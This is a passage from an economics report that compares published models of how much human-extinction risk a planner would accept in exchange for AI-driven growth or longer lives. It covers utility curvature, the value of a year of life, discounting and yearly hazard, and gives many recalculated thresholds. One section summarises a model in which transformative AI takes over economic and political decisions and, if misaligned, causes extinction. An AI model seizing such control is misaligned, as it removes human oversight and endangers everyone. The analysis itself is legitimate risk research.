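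A more direct test would compare how people at different incomes trade consumption against survival. In Jones's utility function, a 1% rise in consumption raises the amount people will pay to avoid a small risk of death by γ + 1/v per cent, which is 2.2% for γ = 2 and 3.2% for γ = 3 (computed here). Louis Kaplow, whose work Chetty summarizes, used estimates of how these payments rise with income to put a limit on γ. If extra money lost its value very quickly as people got richer, the rich would pay far more than others to protect their lives.

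### Consumption that nobody has experienced

All this evidence comes from people at ordinary incomes, and 10% growth would raise consumption far above those levels within a few decades. The formula assumes that γ is the same at every level of consumption, but the evidence Guvenen reviews suggests that the elasticity rises with wealth. If γ falls as people get richer, the formula gives too little weight to extreme growth.

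However, the comparison between rich and poor doesn't prove this, because stockholders may have had a high elasticity to begin with, rather than acquiring one by getting rich. Guvenen notes that people with a low elasticity are reluctant to build up wealth quickly and so have less reason to buy shares.

To show how much depends on the extrapolation, the table compares the two planners whose γ stays constant with two whose γ changes once consumption reaches ten times today's level. All four put the same value on a year of life today. The two cases in which γ changes are new calculations.

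| Utility function | 10% growth | 30% growth | Immediate singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 throughout | 4.9% | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| γ = 2 up to tenfold, then log | 8.3% | 20.1% | 100% |
| Log up to tenfold, then γ = 2 | 17.0% | 22.2% | 25.3% |
| Log throughout | 36.4% | 66.7% | 100% |

Studying people who consume up to ten times today's average would not distinguish the planners in the first two rows. They accept similar risks at 10% growth, because most of the benefit at that rate comes before consumption has risen tenfold. At 30% growth, one accepts three times as much risk as the other, and for a singularity the highest risks they accept are 7% and 100%.

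At 10% growth, the log planner's threshold falls by more than half even if utility starts to level off only after consumption has grown tenfold. A high threshold at that growth rate therefore depends on curvature staying low at consumption levels far beyond those we have evidence for, while a low one mostly requires γ = 2 to hold for the first few doublings.

Some evidence does cover a large rise in living standards. American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870, according to Jones, and working hours have fallen over the past century, but not sharply. Chetty used that decline to estimate γ over the long run. His estimates are somewhat higher than those from studies of individual households, but still no higher than about 2.

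### New goods

Much of what people buy today did not exist in 1870. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society, the Golden Horde, whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would find that each extra horse adds less to wellbeing than the last, and they might conclude that utility has an upper limit. They would be right about horses, but they could not infer from their data how much antibiotics or recorded music would add to wellbeing.

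Trammell argues that standard models understate the benefits of growth because they leave out new products, according to the abstract of a related paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023). He also suggests that people's behaviour today can imply a high γ even if growth would bring large gains. The benefit of extra spending on today's goods may fall quickly, but people still have reason to save because their money will be worth more to them once there are new things to buy. If so, estimates of γ based on a fixed set of goods are a poor guide to how good a much richer future could be.

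In Jones's framework, new goods would raise the upper limit on utility. Suppose that, with γ = 2, goods that only AI could provide add one unit of utility to every year of life from the start, raising the limit from 7 to 8. One unit is the value of a year's current consumption if every dollar counted as much as the last one spent. At 10% growth, the threshold then rises from 4.9% to 17% (computed here). Raising the limit by this amount increases the threshold much more than going from 10% growth to a singularity does.

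Whether the new goods depend on AI matters a great deal. If the same products would arrive without it, they add one unit to both futures, and the threshold falls slightly, to 4.3%. Ordinary growth has steadily brought new inventions, so part of the gain Trammell describes belongs to the future without AI. Chetty's long-run estimates come from a century in which new products kept appearing, and to that extent they already include the effect of new goods arriving at the usual pace. They can't show what would happen if inventions came many times faster.

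### Why Jones rejects γ of 1 or less

Jones favors γ above 1 because he finds it "unappealing" to accept any risk short of certain annihilation in exchange for a singularity, and because a large economic literature concentrates on that range.

The first reason rests on intuition, which is a respectable basis. Philosophers and economists often reject a principle because of what it would require in an extreme case, and few people would accept a 99.9% chance of extinction in return for any amount of consumption. The second reason rests on convention. Economists who prefer γ above 1 for studying saving or business cycles did not choose it with human extinction in mind, and some of the evidence on behaviour, including Chetty's results, points to 1 or below.

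The intuition rules out utility that rises without limit, but it doesn't establish where the limit is. A planner with γ = 1.1 has bounded utility and so avoids the conclusion that Jones dislikes, but would still accept a 57% risk for a singularity. Growiec and Prettner write that only unbounded utility can overturn their cautious result, but in Jones's model a limit on utility leads to caution only if people are already close to it. With Jones's other values, γ must be at least about 1.8 for the highest acceptable risk to fall below 10% (computed here), and the case for a γ that high depends on the evidence from saving.

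## Why do two published calibrations differ by a factor of thousands?

With γ = 2 and 10% growth, Jones's planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. With the same curvature, Growiec and Prettner's planner never accepts more than 0.0014%, even when AI growth is 40% a year. The two calculations are very similar. In both, utility has an upper limit at this curvature, extinction counts as zero, and the highest acceptable risk is the break-even probability. The results differ because the papers use different methods to set the value of a year of life.

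### The setup

Growiec and Prettner study transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. In their account, such an AI brings explosive growth only if it also takes over the main economic and political decisions, because slow human decision-making would otherwise delay everything else. The outcome of a takeover depends on whether the AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals are incompatible with long-run human flourishing.

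The April 2026 version of the paper covers several kinds of catastrophe, some of which arrive later or build up gradually. In the simplest case, which matches Jones's, a misaligned AI causes human extinction immediately and an aligned one lets consumption grow faster forever. The break-even rule is the same as before, and the alternative is a future in which no takeover happens.

The threshold is the probability that AI is misaligned if it takes over, which can be much higher than the overall chance of extinction. In one of the paper's illustrative scenarios, transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving, a 50% chance of then taking over and a 50% chance of being misaligned if it does. The overall chance of immediate extinction is 12.5%, but the threshold should be compared with the 50% chance of misalignment given takeover.

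Without a takeover, consumption grows at 1.75% a year, a rate based on historical data, and with one it grows at 5% to 40% a year. The discount rate ranges from 0.2% to 5%. The thresholds below use a discount rate of 3%.

| Growth with AI | γ = 0.7 | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.2% | 8.7% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| 10% | any risk below 100% | 19.5% | 0.18% | 0.0009% |
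| 20% | any risk below 100% | 34.9% | 0.25% | 0.0011% |
| 30% | any risk below 100% | 45.4% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 40% | any risk below 100% | 52.9% | 0.30% | 0.0012% |

Growiec and Prettner treat γ = 1.5 with 30% growth as their realistic case, which gives a threshold of 0.28%. The paper misprints this as 0.0028% in one sentence, but the table and later discussion both give 0.28%, and recalculation confirms it. With γ = 2, the planner would reject 30% growth if the chance of extinction were more than about one in 87,000.

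### Growth does not explain the gap

Most of the AI growth rates in this table are higher than Jones's 10%, so they should produce higher thresholds than his. The two papers also use different baseline growth and discount rates. Starting from Jones's result for γ = 2 and changing one input at a time shows how much each difference matters. These calculations are this report's own and use the closed form derived earlier.

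| Change to the calculation, γ = 2 | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Jones's baseline with 10% growth | 4.9% |
| Raise AI growth from 10% to 30% | 6.3% |
| Lower baseline growth from 2% to 1.75% | 6.8% |
| Raise the discount rate from 2% to 3% | 7.8% |
| Raise the value of a year of life from 6 to 47,000 | 0.00115% |

The first three changes raise the threshold, moving it further from the one Growiec and Prettner report, but the last cuts it by a factor of about 6,800. Starting from their calibration instead gives the same answer. If their planner faces Jones's growth and discount rates, the threshold is 0.0007%.

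No growth rate could close the gap between the two calibrations. If a year of life is worth 47,000 years of consumption and the discount rate is 3%, a planner would accept a risk of only 0.0013%, even for an immediate singularity.

### Where 47,000 comes from

Growiec and Prettner use the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1−γ)

where C is consumption in multiples of the subsistence minimum, so utility is zero at C = 1. The calculation also needs a number for how far above the minimum people are now. The paper describes its starting point only as today's consumption level and doesn't state the number.

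We can infer the paper's value for current consumption from its log results. In the log case, the closed form for the threshold is δ* = (g − g0)/(vr + g), where v, the value of a year of life, is the logarithm of current consumption. At 5% growth, the paper's threshold is 8.7193% (the table above shows fewer digits). Solving for v gives 10.758, so current consumption is almost exactly 47,000 units. Using 47,000 in the closed form reproduces every threshold in the table, so the inference is close to certain.

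The units are probably dollars per person per year, because 47,000 lies between Jones's two figures for American consumption, about $40,000 in one paper and $56,000 in another. If so, the subsistence minimum is one dollar a year.

Growiec and Prettner say in a footnote that dividing by the minimum makes the utility function independent of the units of measurement. That is true if the minimum is a real quantity, such as the cost of enough food. But if it is just one unit of whatever currency the data use, the threshold depends heavily on the units. For γ = 2 and 30% growth, counting consumption in cents would cut the threshold to about 0.00001%, and counting it in thousands of dollars would raise it to 1.2% (computed here).

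### What a year of life is worth in each paper

Applying the earlier definition of v to this utility function gives

v = (C^(γ−1) − 1) / (γ−1)

With γ = 2, this is C − 1. When C is 47,000 units, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. With γ = 1.5, the square root of 47,000 is about 217, so v is 2 × 216, or about 432. With the same subsistence minimum, raising γ from 1.5 to 2 makes a year of life more than 100 times as valuable.

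Jones prevents this by adjusting the constant ū so that v is 6 at every curvature. Growiec and Prettner's model has no such constant, so the curvature and the subsistence minimum determine v.

When γ = 2, someone with $10 a year would have 90% of the highest possible utility, someone with $100 would have 99%, and someone with $47,000 would have 99.998%. AI can't add much utility for people that close to the limit, however much it raises growth, and extinction would take away almost all the utility they could have.

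The next table uses 30% AI growth and the 3% discount rate. The threshold is the rise in steady utility from AI divided by the steady utility of the future with AI. The figures for v = 6 are new calculations.

| Curvature | What AI adds | Value of a year of life at 47,000 units | Threshold | Threshold if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log) | 9.4 | 10.8 | 45.4% | 58.9% |
| γ = 1.5 | 1.2 | 432 | 0.28% | 15.8% |
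| γ = 2 | 0.54 | 47,000 | 0.00115% | 7.8% |

With γ = 2, AI adds 0.54 to utility in both calibrations. If v is 6, steady utility with AI is 6.9, and 0.54 is 7.8% of that. If v is 47,000, 0.54 is about one part in 87,000 of steady utility with AI.

With log utility the two calibrations roughly agree, because the logarithm of 47,000 is not far above 6. At γ = 0.7 the difference reverses. A year of life is then worth only 3.2 years of consumption, so the planner in Growiec and Prettner accepts more risk than one with v = 6 would. At 5% growth, for example, the threshold is 40% instead of 28% (computed here).

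Growiec and Prettner attribute their cautious conclusion to realistic risk aversion, meaning γ above 1, but these results show that it also depends on v. With γ = 1.5 and the same growth and discount rates, setting v to 6 raises the threshold from 0.28% to nearly 16%. A planner who accepts that much risk is not demanding the "almost" completely safe AI that the paper says its planner would want.

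### What people pay to avoid danger

We can judge a value of v by what it implies about ordinary safety decisions. With Jones's figures of $40,000 in consumption and 40 remaining years, v = 6 corresponds to a value of a statistical life of about $10 million, as he intends. The log case in Growiec and Prettner implies about $17 million, which is close to what American agencies use. Their case with γ = 1.5 implies about $690 million, and γ = 2 implies about $75 billion (all computed here).

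Someone with the γ = 2 preferences would behave very differently from most people. To remove a one-in-10,000 risk of dying today, they would give up 82% of their consumption every year for the rest of their life. With γ = 1.5, they would give up about 4%. Jones's planner, also with γ = 2, would give up 0.06%, or about $24 a year (computed here).

Growiec and Prettner find something similar when they calculate what society should pay to avoid AI catastrophe. They report figures only for γ = 1 (log utility) because, at higher values, the planner would either refuse to build the AI at all or spend nearly all consumption on preventing extinction. They present the log results as a conservative lower bound. Of their three cases with γ of 1 or more, the log case is also the only one roughly consistent with what people pay for safety.

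The figure of 6 is open to dispute, but not by the factor of 72 needed to reach 432. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, doubling v to 12 lowers the threshold from 7.8% to 4.2% with γ = 2, and from 15.8% to 8.9% with γ = 1.5. Using the higher figure for American consumption reduces v to about 4.5 and raises the thresholds to 10.0% and 19.7% (computed here). Reasonable disagreement about the value of a statistical life therefore changes the threshold by a factor of about two.

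A better argument for a high v is that what people pay to reduce their own small risks may be a poor guide to what humanity should pay to avoid extinction, because extinction would also end every project and every future generation. Although Jones's planner gives extinction no extra weight for this, another planner could add a penalty. But to reproduce the thresholds in Growiec and Prettner, that penalty would have to make extinction about 57 times as bad as it is for a planner with v = 6 if γ is 1.5, and about 6,800 times as bad if γ is 2 (computed here).

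Growiec and Prettner don't argue for any such penalty. Their planner, like Jones's, values the future by adding up ordinary yearly utilities. But they warn that it is unclear how people's willingness to shift consumption over time relates to their caution about existential risk. They call this "uncharted territory" and ask readers to treat the results carefully.

### The case for a subsistence minimum

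Jones's method also has a weakness. With γ = 2, his utility function is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to the American average. Utility is negative for anyone who consumes less than one-seventh of that average, or about $5,700 a year, so the planner would count their death as an improvement.

This is plainly wrong as a description of poor people's lives. According to Jones, American living standards are about 50 times those in the least developed countries, where conditions are not much better than they were for most people through most of history. The formula gives a utility of −43 at one-fiftieth of American consumption, yet people living at that level try to stay alive, as people always have.

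Growiec and Prettner avoid this problem by assuming that nobody who consumes enough to survive has a life with a value below zero. It makes sense to put the zero point close to the level at which people die, but their minimum of one dollar a year is far below that level. People in the poorest countries consume roughly 940 times as much, if current American consumption is $47,000 and Jones's ratio of 50 is about right.

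A more plausible minimum of $500 a year, or about $1.40 a day, would put current consumption at 94 times subsistence. The table shows how this and other choices affect the result at 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, again with current consumption at $47,000. The first row matches the published results, and the other rows are new calculations.

| Subsistence minimum | Current consumption as a multiple | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
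|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 a year | 47,000 | 45.4% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| $100 a year | 470 | 58.3% | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| $500 a year | 94 | 64.7% | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| $1,000 a year | 47 | 68.0% | 9.1% | 1.2% |

Raising the minimum from $1 to $500 multiplies the threshold by about 23 with γ = 1.5 and by 500 with γ = 2. Changing the growth rate has a much smaller effect at the same curvature. In the paper's table, raising growth from 5% to 40% multiplies the threshold by 2.8 with γ = 1.5 and by 2.2 with γ = 2.

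Even with a $500 minimum, the planner with γ = 2 accepts an extinction risk of at most 0.6%, compared with 7.8% when v is 6. This planner still values a year of life at 93 years of consumption, which implies a value of a statistical life of about $150 million. With γ = 1.5, the remaining difference is proportionally smaller, at 6.4% compared with 15.8%.

### Can both anchors be right?

Suppose a year of life is worth six years of consumption today and nothing when consumption is $500 a year. With this kind of utility function, both conditions hold only if γ, the curvature, is about 1.12, and the threshold at 30% growth is then 38% (computed here). That γ is a little above the average in Chetty's work on labour supply and well below the estimates from saving. Someone who is confident that γ is 2 has to drop one of the two conditions or stop assuming that curvature is the same at every level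 of consumption.

Constant curvature is the easiest assumption to drop, because consumption starts at today's level and rises in both futures the planner compares. The threshold therefore depends on the value of life at today's consumption and on how utility changes above that level. The shape of utility between subsistence and today's level matters only if the planner uses it to calculate v, as Growiec and Prettner do. Their calculation relies on γ staying the same as consumption rises from $1 to $47,000, which is more than 15 doublings.

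For example, if utility is logarithmic from $500 up to today's consumption and γ is 2 above that, a year of life today is worth 4.5 years of consumption, and the threshold at 30% growth is 9.9%. If γ is instead 2 all the way down to $500, the threshold is 0.6% (both thresholds computed here). The two planners agree on the subsistence level and on the value of extra consumption to people richer than today. They disagree only about its value to people poorer than today, whom the choice does not affect.

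Jones's anchor is better for Americans because it measures the starting value directly instead of inferring it from consumption levels that few Americans experience. It is also based on evidence, though that evidence comes from small risks. A planner for the whole world can't use his formula with γ = 2 unchanged, since it would assign negative utility to much of the population. That planner would need evidence on what people in poor countries pay to protect their own lives, and would probably have to let curvature vary with income.

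## How do patience and longer lives change the effect of growth?

Most of the calculations so far have used an effective discount rate, r, of 2%. A more patient planner would use a lower rate and so give more weight to the distant future, when a fast-growing economy would be far richer than an ordinary one. Such a planner would accept more risk for the same growth with log utility, but usually not with bounded utility.

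The table gives the threshold for 10% growth at five discount rates, with baseline growth of 2% and v = 6 as before. The figures are new calculations, except for those in the 2% row.

| Discount rate (r) | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61.5% | 6.2% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 50.0% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 36.4% | 10.3% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 20.0% | 9.5% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
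| 10% | 11.4% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 3.0% |

Cutting the discount rate from 2% to 0.5% raises the log planner's threshold from 36% to 62% and lowers the γ = 2 planner's from 4.9% to 2.2%. Curvature therefore makes a bigger difference when planners are more patient. The log threshold is 3.5 times the γ = 2 threshold at a discount rate of 5%, and 28 times at 0.5%.

### Why patience pulls in opposite directions

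A lower discount rate increases both the gain from using the AI and the value of the future with it, so the highest acceptable extinction risk rises only if the gain increases by a larger percentage.

| | Gain from AI | Value of the future with AI | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility, r = 2% | 200 | 550 | 36.4% |
| Log utility, r = 0.5% | 3,200 | 5,200 | 61.5% |
| γ = 2, r = 2% | 16.7 | 341.7 | 4.9% |
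| γ = 2, r = 0.5% | 30.5 | 1,390.5 | 2.2% |

At the lower discount rate, the log planner's gain from AI is 16 times as large, while the future at stake is worth about nine and a half times as much. The gain rises more because the AI economy's lead grows every year, and with log utility a given percentage lead is worth the same however rich people become. As the discount rate approaches zero, the highest extinction risk this planner would accept approaches 1 − g0/g, or 80%.

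With γ = 2, the gain less than doubles, while the future at stake quadruples in value. The gain grows so little because it is temporary. Ordinary growth also takes people towards the upper limit of 7 units of utility a year, only more slowly. Without discounting, the advantage of 10% growth over 2% growth adds up to 40 units over all time, which is less than seven years of life at today's utility of 6. The planner has to risk an endless future to get those 40 units, so the threshold falls to zero as the discount rate does.

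Jones gives a similar explanation for the singularity. A planner who hardly discounts risks an infinite future for a finite benefit. This explanation depends on ordinary growth, because without it the gain from a singularity would never fade, and the γ = 2 threshold would stay at one-seventh whatever the discount rate. Patience makes planners with bounded utility cautious because they can wait for ordinary growth to bring nearly the same standard of living.

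### The turning point

Very impatient planners don't accept much risk for growth either. The benefits take years to build up, and by then an impatient planner has largely stopped caring. The threshold is therefore highest at some discount rate in between. Setting the derivative of the threshold formula with respect to r equal to zero gives that rate:

r = √{(γ−1) × g0 × g × [1 + (γ−1)v] / v}

For γ = 2 and 10% growth, this discount rate is the square root of 0.02 × 0.10 × 7/6, or about 4.8%. Below that rate, more patience lowers the threshold. The American and British governments use rates of 2–4%, which are below 4.8%, as is most of the range that Growiec and Prettner test.

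The turning point is 2.6% for γ = 1.5 and 9.3% for γ = 3. It also depends on how much AI raises growth. With γ = 2, it is 2.6% if AI raises growth to 3% and 8.4% if AI raises it to 30%. An immediate singularity has no turning point because its benefits arrive at once, so impatience does not reduce their value.

Growiec and Prettner state as a general result that a more patient population would tolerate a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their reason is that a lower discount rate raises the value of the extra consumption that fast growth will bring. This is correct as far as it goes, but the future that extinction would destroy also becomes more valuable. Their own thresholds for 30% growth support the claim only when utility is unbounded:

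| Discount rate | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 87.9% | 0.080% | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 69.3% | 0.217% | 0.0007% |
| 3% | 45.4% | 0.280% | 0.0012% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 0.278% | 0.0013% |

With γ = 2, their most patient planner accepts about a sixth of the risk that their least patient one does. With γ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, the threshold changes little between 5% and 3% and then falls by more than two-thirds as the rate drops to 0.2%. The turning-point formula predicts both patterns. With their inputs, the peak is at 3.6% for γ = 1.5 and at 7.2% for γ = 2, above any rate they try. (One entry for γ = 1.5 looks like a copying error. At 5% growth and 1% discounting, the paper repeats its figure for 10% growth, 0.17%, where recalculation gives 0.11%.)

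### When AI also lengthens lives

So far the discount rate has been the same in both futures. AI could change that by reducing ordinary mortality, which is one of the components of r. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) explains this with a model by the economist Olivier Blanchard, in which mortality alone makes people discount the future. If 1% of people die each year, the chance of being alive to enjoy a future benefit falls by 1% with each year of waiting. Halving the death rate would also halve this part of the discount rate, but only in the future where the AI is used and goes well.

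Jones argues that an AI capable of producing 10% growth might also cure cancer and heart disease. He considers a case in which it cuts mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year. His model assumes the same risk of death at every age, so life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years. With AI, the effective discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%.

At 10% growth, the threshold becomes 57.2% for γ = 1.01, 29.0% for γ = 2 and 26.5% for γ = 3. The middle column below keeps the halved mortality but leaves growth at 2%, to show how much of the change comes from growth. The figures in that column are new calculations, and the rest are his.

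| Curvature | 10% growth, same mortality | 2% growth, half the mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35.0% | 28.3% | 57.2% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% |

For γ = 2, the ordinary future is worth 325, as before. Halving mortality without any extra growth raises that to 7/0.015 − 1/0.035, or 438. Adding 10% growth raises it only to 458. Faster growth raises the threshold by about three percentage points with γ = 2 and one with γ = 3, but by 29 points with near-log utility.

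Even a singularity barely changes this. Combined with halved mortality, it gives a threshold of 30.4% for γ = 2 and 26.9% for γ = 3. A planner with these values of γ who expects AI to halve mortality has little reason to care whether growth will be 2%, 10% or infinite. The medical forecast matters far more, even when the expected gain is much smaller than a doubling of life expectancy. Raising life expectancy from 100 to about 110 years with γ = 2, or to about 104 with γ = 3, justifies as much risk as permanent growth of 10% (both figures computed here).

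### Why survival gains escape diminishing returns

Extra consumption improves years people would have lived anyway, which with bounded utility are already close to as good as they can get, whereas an extra year of life adds a full year's utility. If wellbeing stays constant at any level, an endless stream of it is worth 1/0.02, or 50 times the yearly amount, without AI, and 1/0.015, or about 67 times, with AI that halves mortality. The yearly amount cancels, so the highest acceptable extinction risk is 1 − 0.015/0.02, or 25%.

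The threshold no longer depends on the curvature of utility or the value of a year of life, which account for most of the disagreement in this subject. Valuing life more makes extinction worse and longevity better in the same proportion. Jones describes mortality reductions as "in the same units" as existential risk. In Growiec and Prettner's calibration, the same halving of mortality would lower a 3% discount rate to 2.5% and give a threshold of about 17% (computed here). This holds even with γ = 2, where their planner accepts almost no risk for growth alone.

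Getting richer strengthens the preference for more years over more goods. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, but it would be worth 69 to someone ten times as rich. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) cites earlier work on health care by Robert Hall and Charles Jones, who argued that societies spend a larger share of their income on extending life as they get richer because the value of additional spending on other things falls faster.

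The 25% threshold does depend on when the medical gains arrive and whether they would have come anyway. Jones assumes that mortality halves immediately with AI and stays at 1% forever without it. Bostrom expects that even very capable AI, short of fully deployed superintelligence, would take a while to reduce death rates much, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach many people. If the halving were delayed by 20 years, the threshold at constant wellbeing would be 18%. If it came immediately but ordinary medicine would have achieved it 50 years later, the threshold would be 16% (both figures are this report's calculations).

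### Very low discount rates

Jones also works out what happens when a planner puts much more weight on the future. He lowers impatience minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%, so that births outweigh impatience. Adding 1% mortality gives an effective discount rate of 0.55% without AI. If AI halves mortality, the rate with AI is only 0.05%. His thresholds for an immediate singularity are:

| Curvature | Same mortality, baseline discounting | Same mortality, low discounting | Half the mortality, baseline discounting | Half the mortality, low discounting |
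|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| γ = 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| γ = 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

If mortality doesn't change, patience makes the planner more cautious, and the thresholds fall to 3.1% and 0.9%. If AI halves mortality, the thresholds rise above 90%. Growth accounts for almost none of that rise. With halved mortality and constant wellbeing, the threshold would be 1 − 0.05/0.55, or 90.9%, and for γ = 2 the singularity adds only about 0.03 of a percentage point to the threshold under halved mortality and ordinary growth (computed here).

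These thresholds are very high because the chosen discount rate, −0.45%, is close to the point where the model stops giving finite values. At −0.5%, the future with AI would have infinite value, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. The threshold for halved mortality at constant wellbeing falls from 91% at −0.45% to 67% at −0.25% and 50% at zero (the last two computed here). The direction of Jones's result is solid, but the 91% figure mostly reflects how close his discount rate is to −0.5%.

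### Are the extra people a benefit?

Jones holds the birth rate constant as a share of the population, so when the death rate falls by half a percentage point, the population grows half a point faster every year, forever. After 500 years it would be about 12 times as large as it would have been otherwise (computed here), and the planner counts the wellbeing of all those additional people as a benefit of AI. Someone could fairly object that longer lives are good, but that creating more people is not in itself a reason to risk everybody's life.

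harsimony shows where the assumption leads. In Jones's formula for a singularity, the acceptable risk rises in a straight line with population growth after AI, and it eventually passes 100%, which makes no sense. harsimony then tries versions in which additional people add less and less to the total. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the planner accepts a 52% risk when all people count equally, 36% when value rises with the logarithm of population, and 8% with a formula that levels off faster.

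A planner could also ignore population size. Growiec and Prettner distinguish a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing from one who averages it across the people alive at each moment. The second planner would accept no extinction risk to halve mortality if consumption didn't rise, because average wellbeing would stay the same. That seems too strict, since it treats one person living for 200 years as no better than two people living for 100 years each, one after the other, even though most people would give up a lot to avoid being replaced.

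Jones is aware of the problem and replies with a simpler example. The same number of people are born every year, they all live for a fixed number of years at constant wellbeing, and the planner doesn't discount future wellbeing. Doubling lifespans doubles the number of people alive at any time, and the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to achieve this. The population no longer grows without end, and the entire benefit comes from longer lives rather than extra births.

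This is a good answer to the objection, but it supports a threshold of 50%, not one above 90%. We can extend it to a planner who discounts. Suppose the number of births each year is constant, wellbeing is constant, and AI lowers yearly mortality from m0 to m1. With pure time preference ρ (rho), the threshold is

δ* = (m0 − m1) / (ρ + m0)

For halved mortality, this is 50% if pure time preference (ρ) is zero, 25% if it is 1% and 17% if it is 2% (all computed here). The formula is the same for a planner who cares only about people alive today. Jones's baseline thresholds for longer lives therefore don't depend on extra people, provided ρ is 1%. His thresholds above 90% do, unless the planner values the future more than the present.

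### Is the hundredth extra year worth as much as the first?

Bostrom takes the perspective of existing people from the start. He compares immediately launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, with never launching it. If successful AI cuts yearly mortality from m0 to m1 and multiplies the quality of each year by some factor q, launching increases the expected quality-adjusted life of people alive today as long as the extinction risk is below 1 − m1/(q × m0). If mortality halves and quality doesn't change, this threshold is again 50%. In his much more optimistic main case, he supposes that rejuvenation could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. The average person would then have about 1,400 years left instead of 40, and the threshold would be 97%.

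Suppose people discount their own future years at 3%, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate. The threshold for the 1,400-year life then falls from 97% to 44% (computed here), because most of the extra centuries are too far away to count for much.

In both Bostrom's simplest model and Jones's, every additional year of life is equally valuable, apart from discounting. This assumption is part of the reason survival gains don't have diminishing returns. Bostrom doubts that most people value their lives this way. He writes that few would take a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately, which is the gamble at which Jones's undiscounted planner breaks even. To allow for this, Bostrom applies diminishing returns to life-years, using a curvature of 0.26 as a typical value from health economics. Applied to undiscounted lifespans, this lowers the highest acceptable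 risk for halved mortality from 50% to 40% (computed here). The curvature is much lower than the values of 1 to 3 that Jones uses for consumption, so extra years would still justify far more risk than extra growth does when γ is 2 or 3.

The longevity gain would shrink much further on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond it is not much better. Someone who held this view would see little benefit in a 200-year life, and so would accept little more than the small extinction risks that growth alone can justify. Bostrom rejects the view. He suspects it appeals to people because old age today usually brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI might remove. He also points out that very old people tend to value more life highly even now. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most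 one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

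## What if the risk builds up for as long as the AI runs?

So far, the planner has faced a one-time risk of extinction when the AI starts. An AI could also pose some risk every year it runs, in which case the planner must decide both whether to start it and how long to run it. Jones opens his paper with a simple model of this choice.

While the AI runs, consumption grows at rate g and there is an annual hazard, h, of extinction. After T years of use, consumption is e^(gT) times today's level and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−hT). The planner then switches the AI off, and consumption stays where it is forever. To keep the arithmetic short, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, at the beginning. The planner therefore picks T to make this as large as possible:

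e^(−hT) × u(e^(gT))

One more year of use costs h × u(c), the chance of extinction times the utility of being alive. It adds g × c × u′(c), the extra consumption times what each unit is worth. The planner stops when the two are equal. Dividing both by c × u′(c) turns the left side into the value of a year of life, v, and gives the stopping rule:

v(c) = g/h

Suppose growth is 10% and the hazard is 1%. At today's consumption, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so the 1% chance of extinction from using the AI for another year is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That year of use also raises consumption by 10%, so the planner goes ahead. Both percentages apply equally to every future year, so the discount rate doesn't affect the decision.

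By the same comparison, the planner starts using the AI only if g/h is greater than today's v. With v = 6, the highest acceptable hazard is therefore g/6, which is 0.33% a year at 2% growth, 1.7% at 10% and 5% at 30%. Tripling growth triples the acceptable hazard, without the flattening seen in thresholds for one-time risks. Curvature (γ) doesn't affect this limit, because every planner in Jones's calibration puts the same value on a year of life today.

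A different v changes the answer in proportion. With the values of v implied by Growiec and Prettner's utility function, the highest hazard worth starting with at 30% growth would be 2.8% a year for log utility, 0.07% for γ = 1.5 and 0.0006% for γ = 2 (computed here). As with a one-time gamble, poorer people would accept more risk. In Jones's formula with γ = 2 and 10% growth, the limit is 4% a year for someone with half the average American consumption and 0.8% for someone with twice the average (computed here).

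### The risk a planner chooses

As the AI runs, people get richer and v rises, until the risk from another year of use outweighs the benefit. With 10% growth and a 1% hazard, that happens when v reaches 10. For log utility, v is 6 + log c, so consumption must first rise 55-fold. For γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, so a 57% rise is enough.

The first three columns of figures below are Jones's results. The last two, calculated for this report, show how long the planner could be forced to run the same AI before it would have been better never to have had it.

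| Curvature | Years of use chosen | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Extinction risk chosen | Break-even years of use | Extinction risk at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% | 95 | 61% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 10 | 9.6% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 5.3 | 5.2% |

If the hazard is 2% instead of 1%, none of these planners uses the AI at all, because 2% is above the starting limit of 1.7%. Jones says he made up both hazard figures for illustration. Raising the hazard from 1% to 2% takes a planner with log utility from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to not using the AI.

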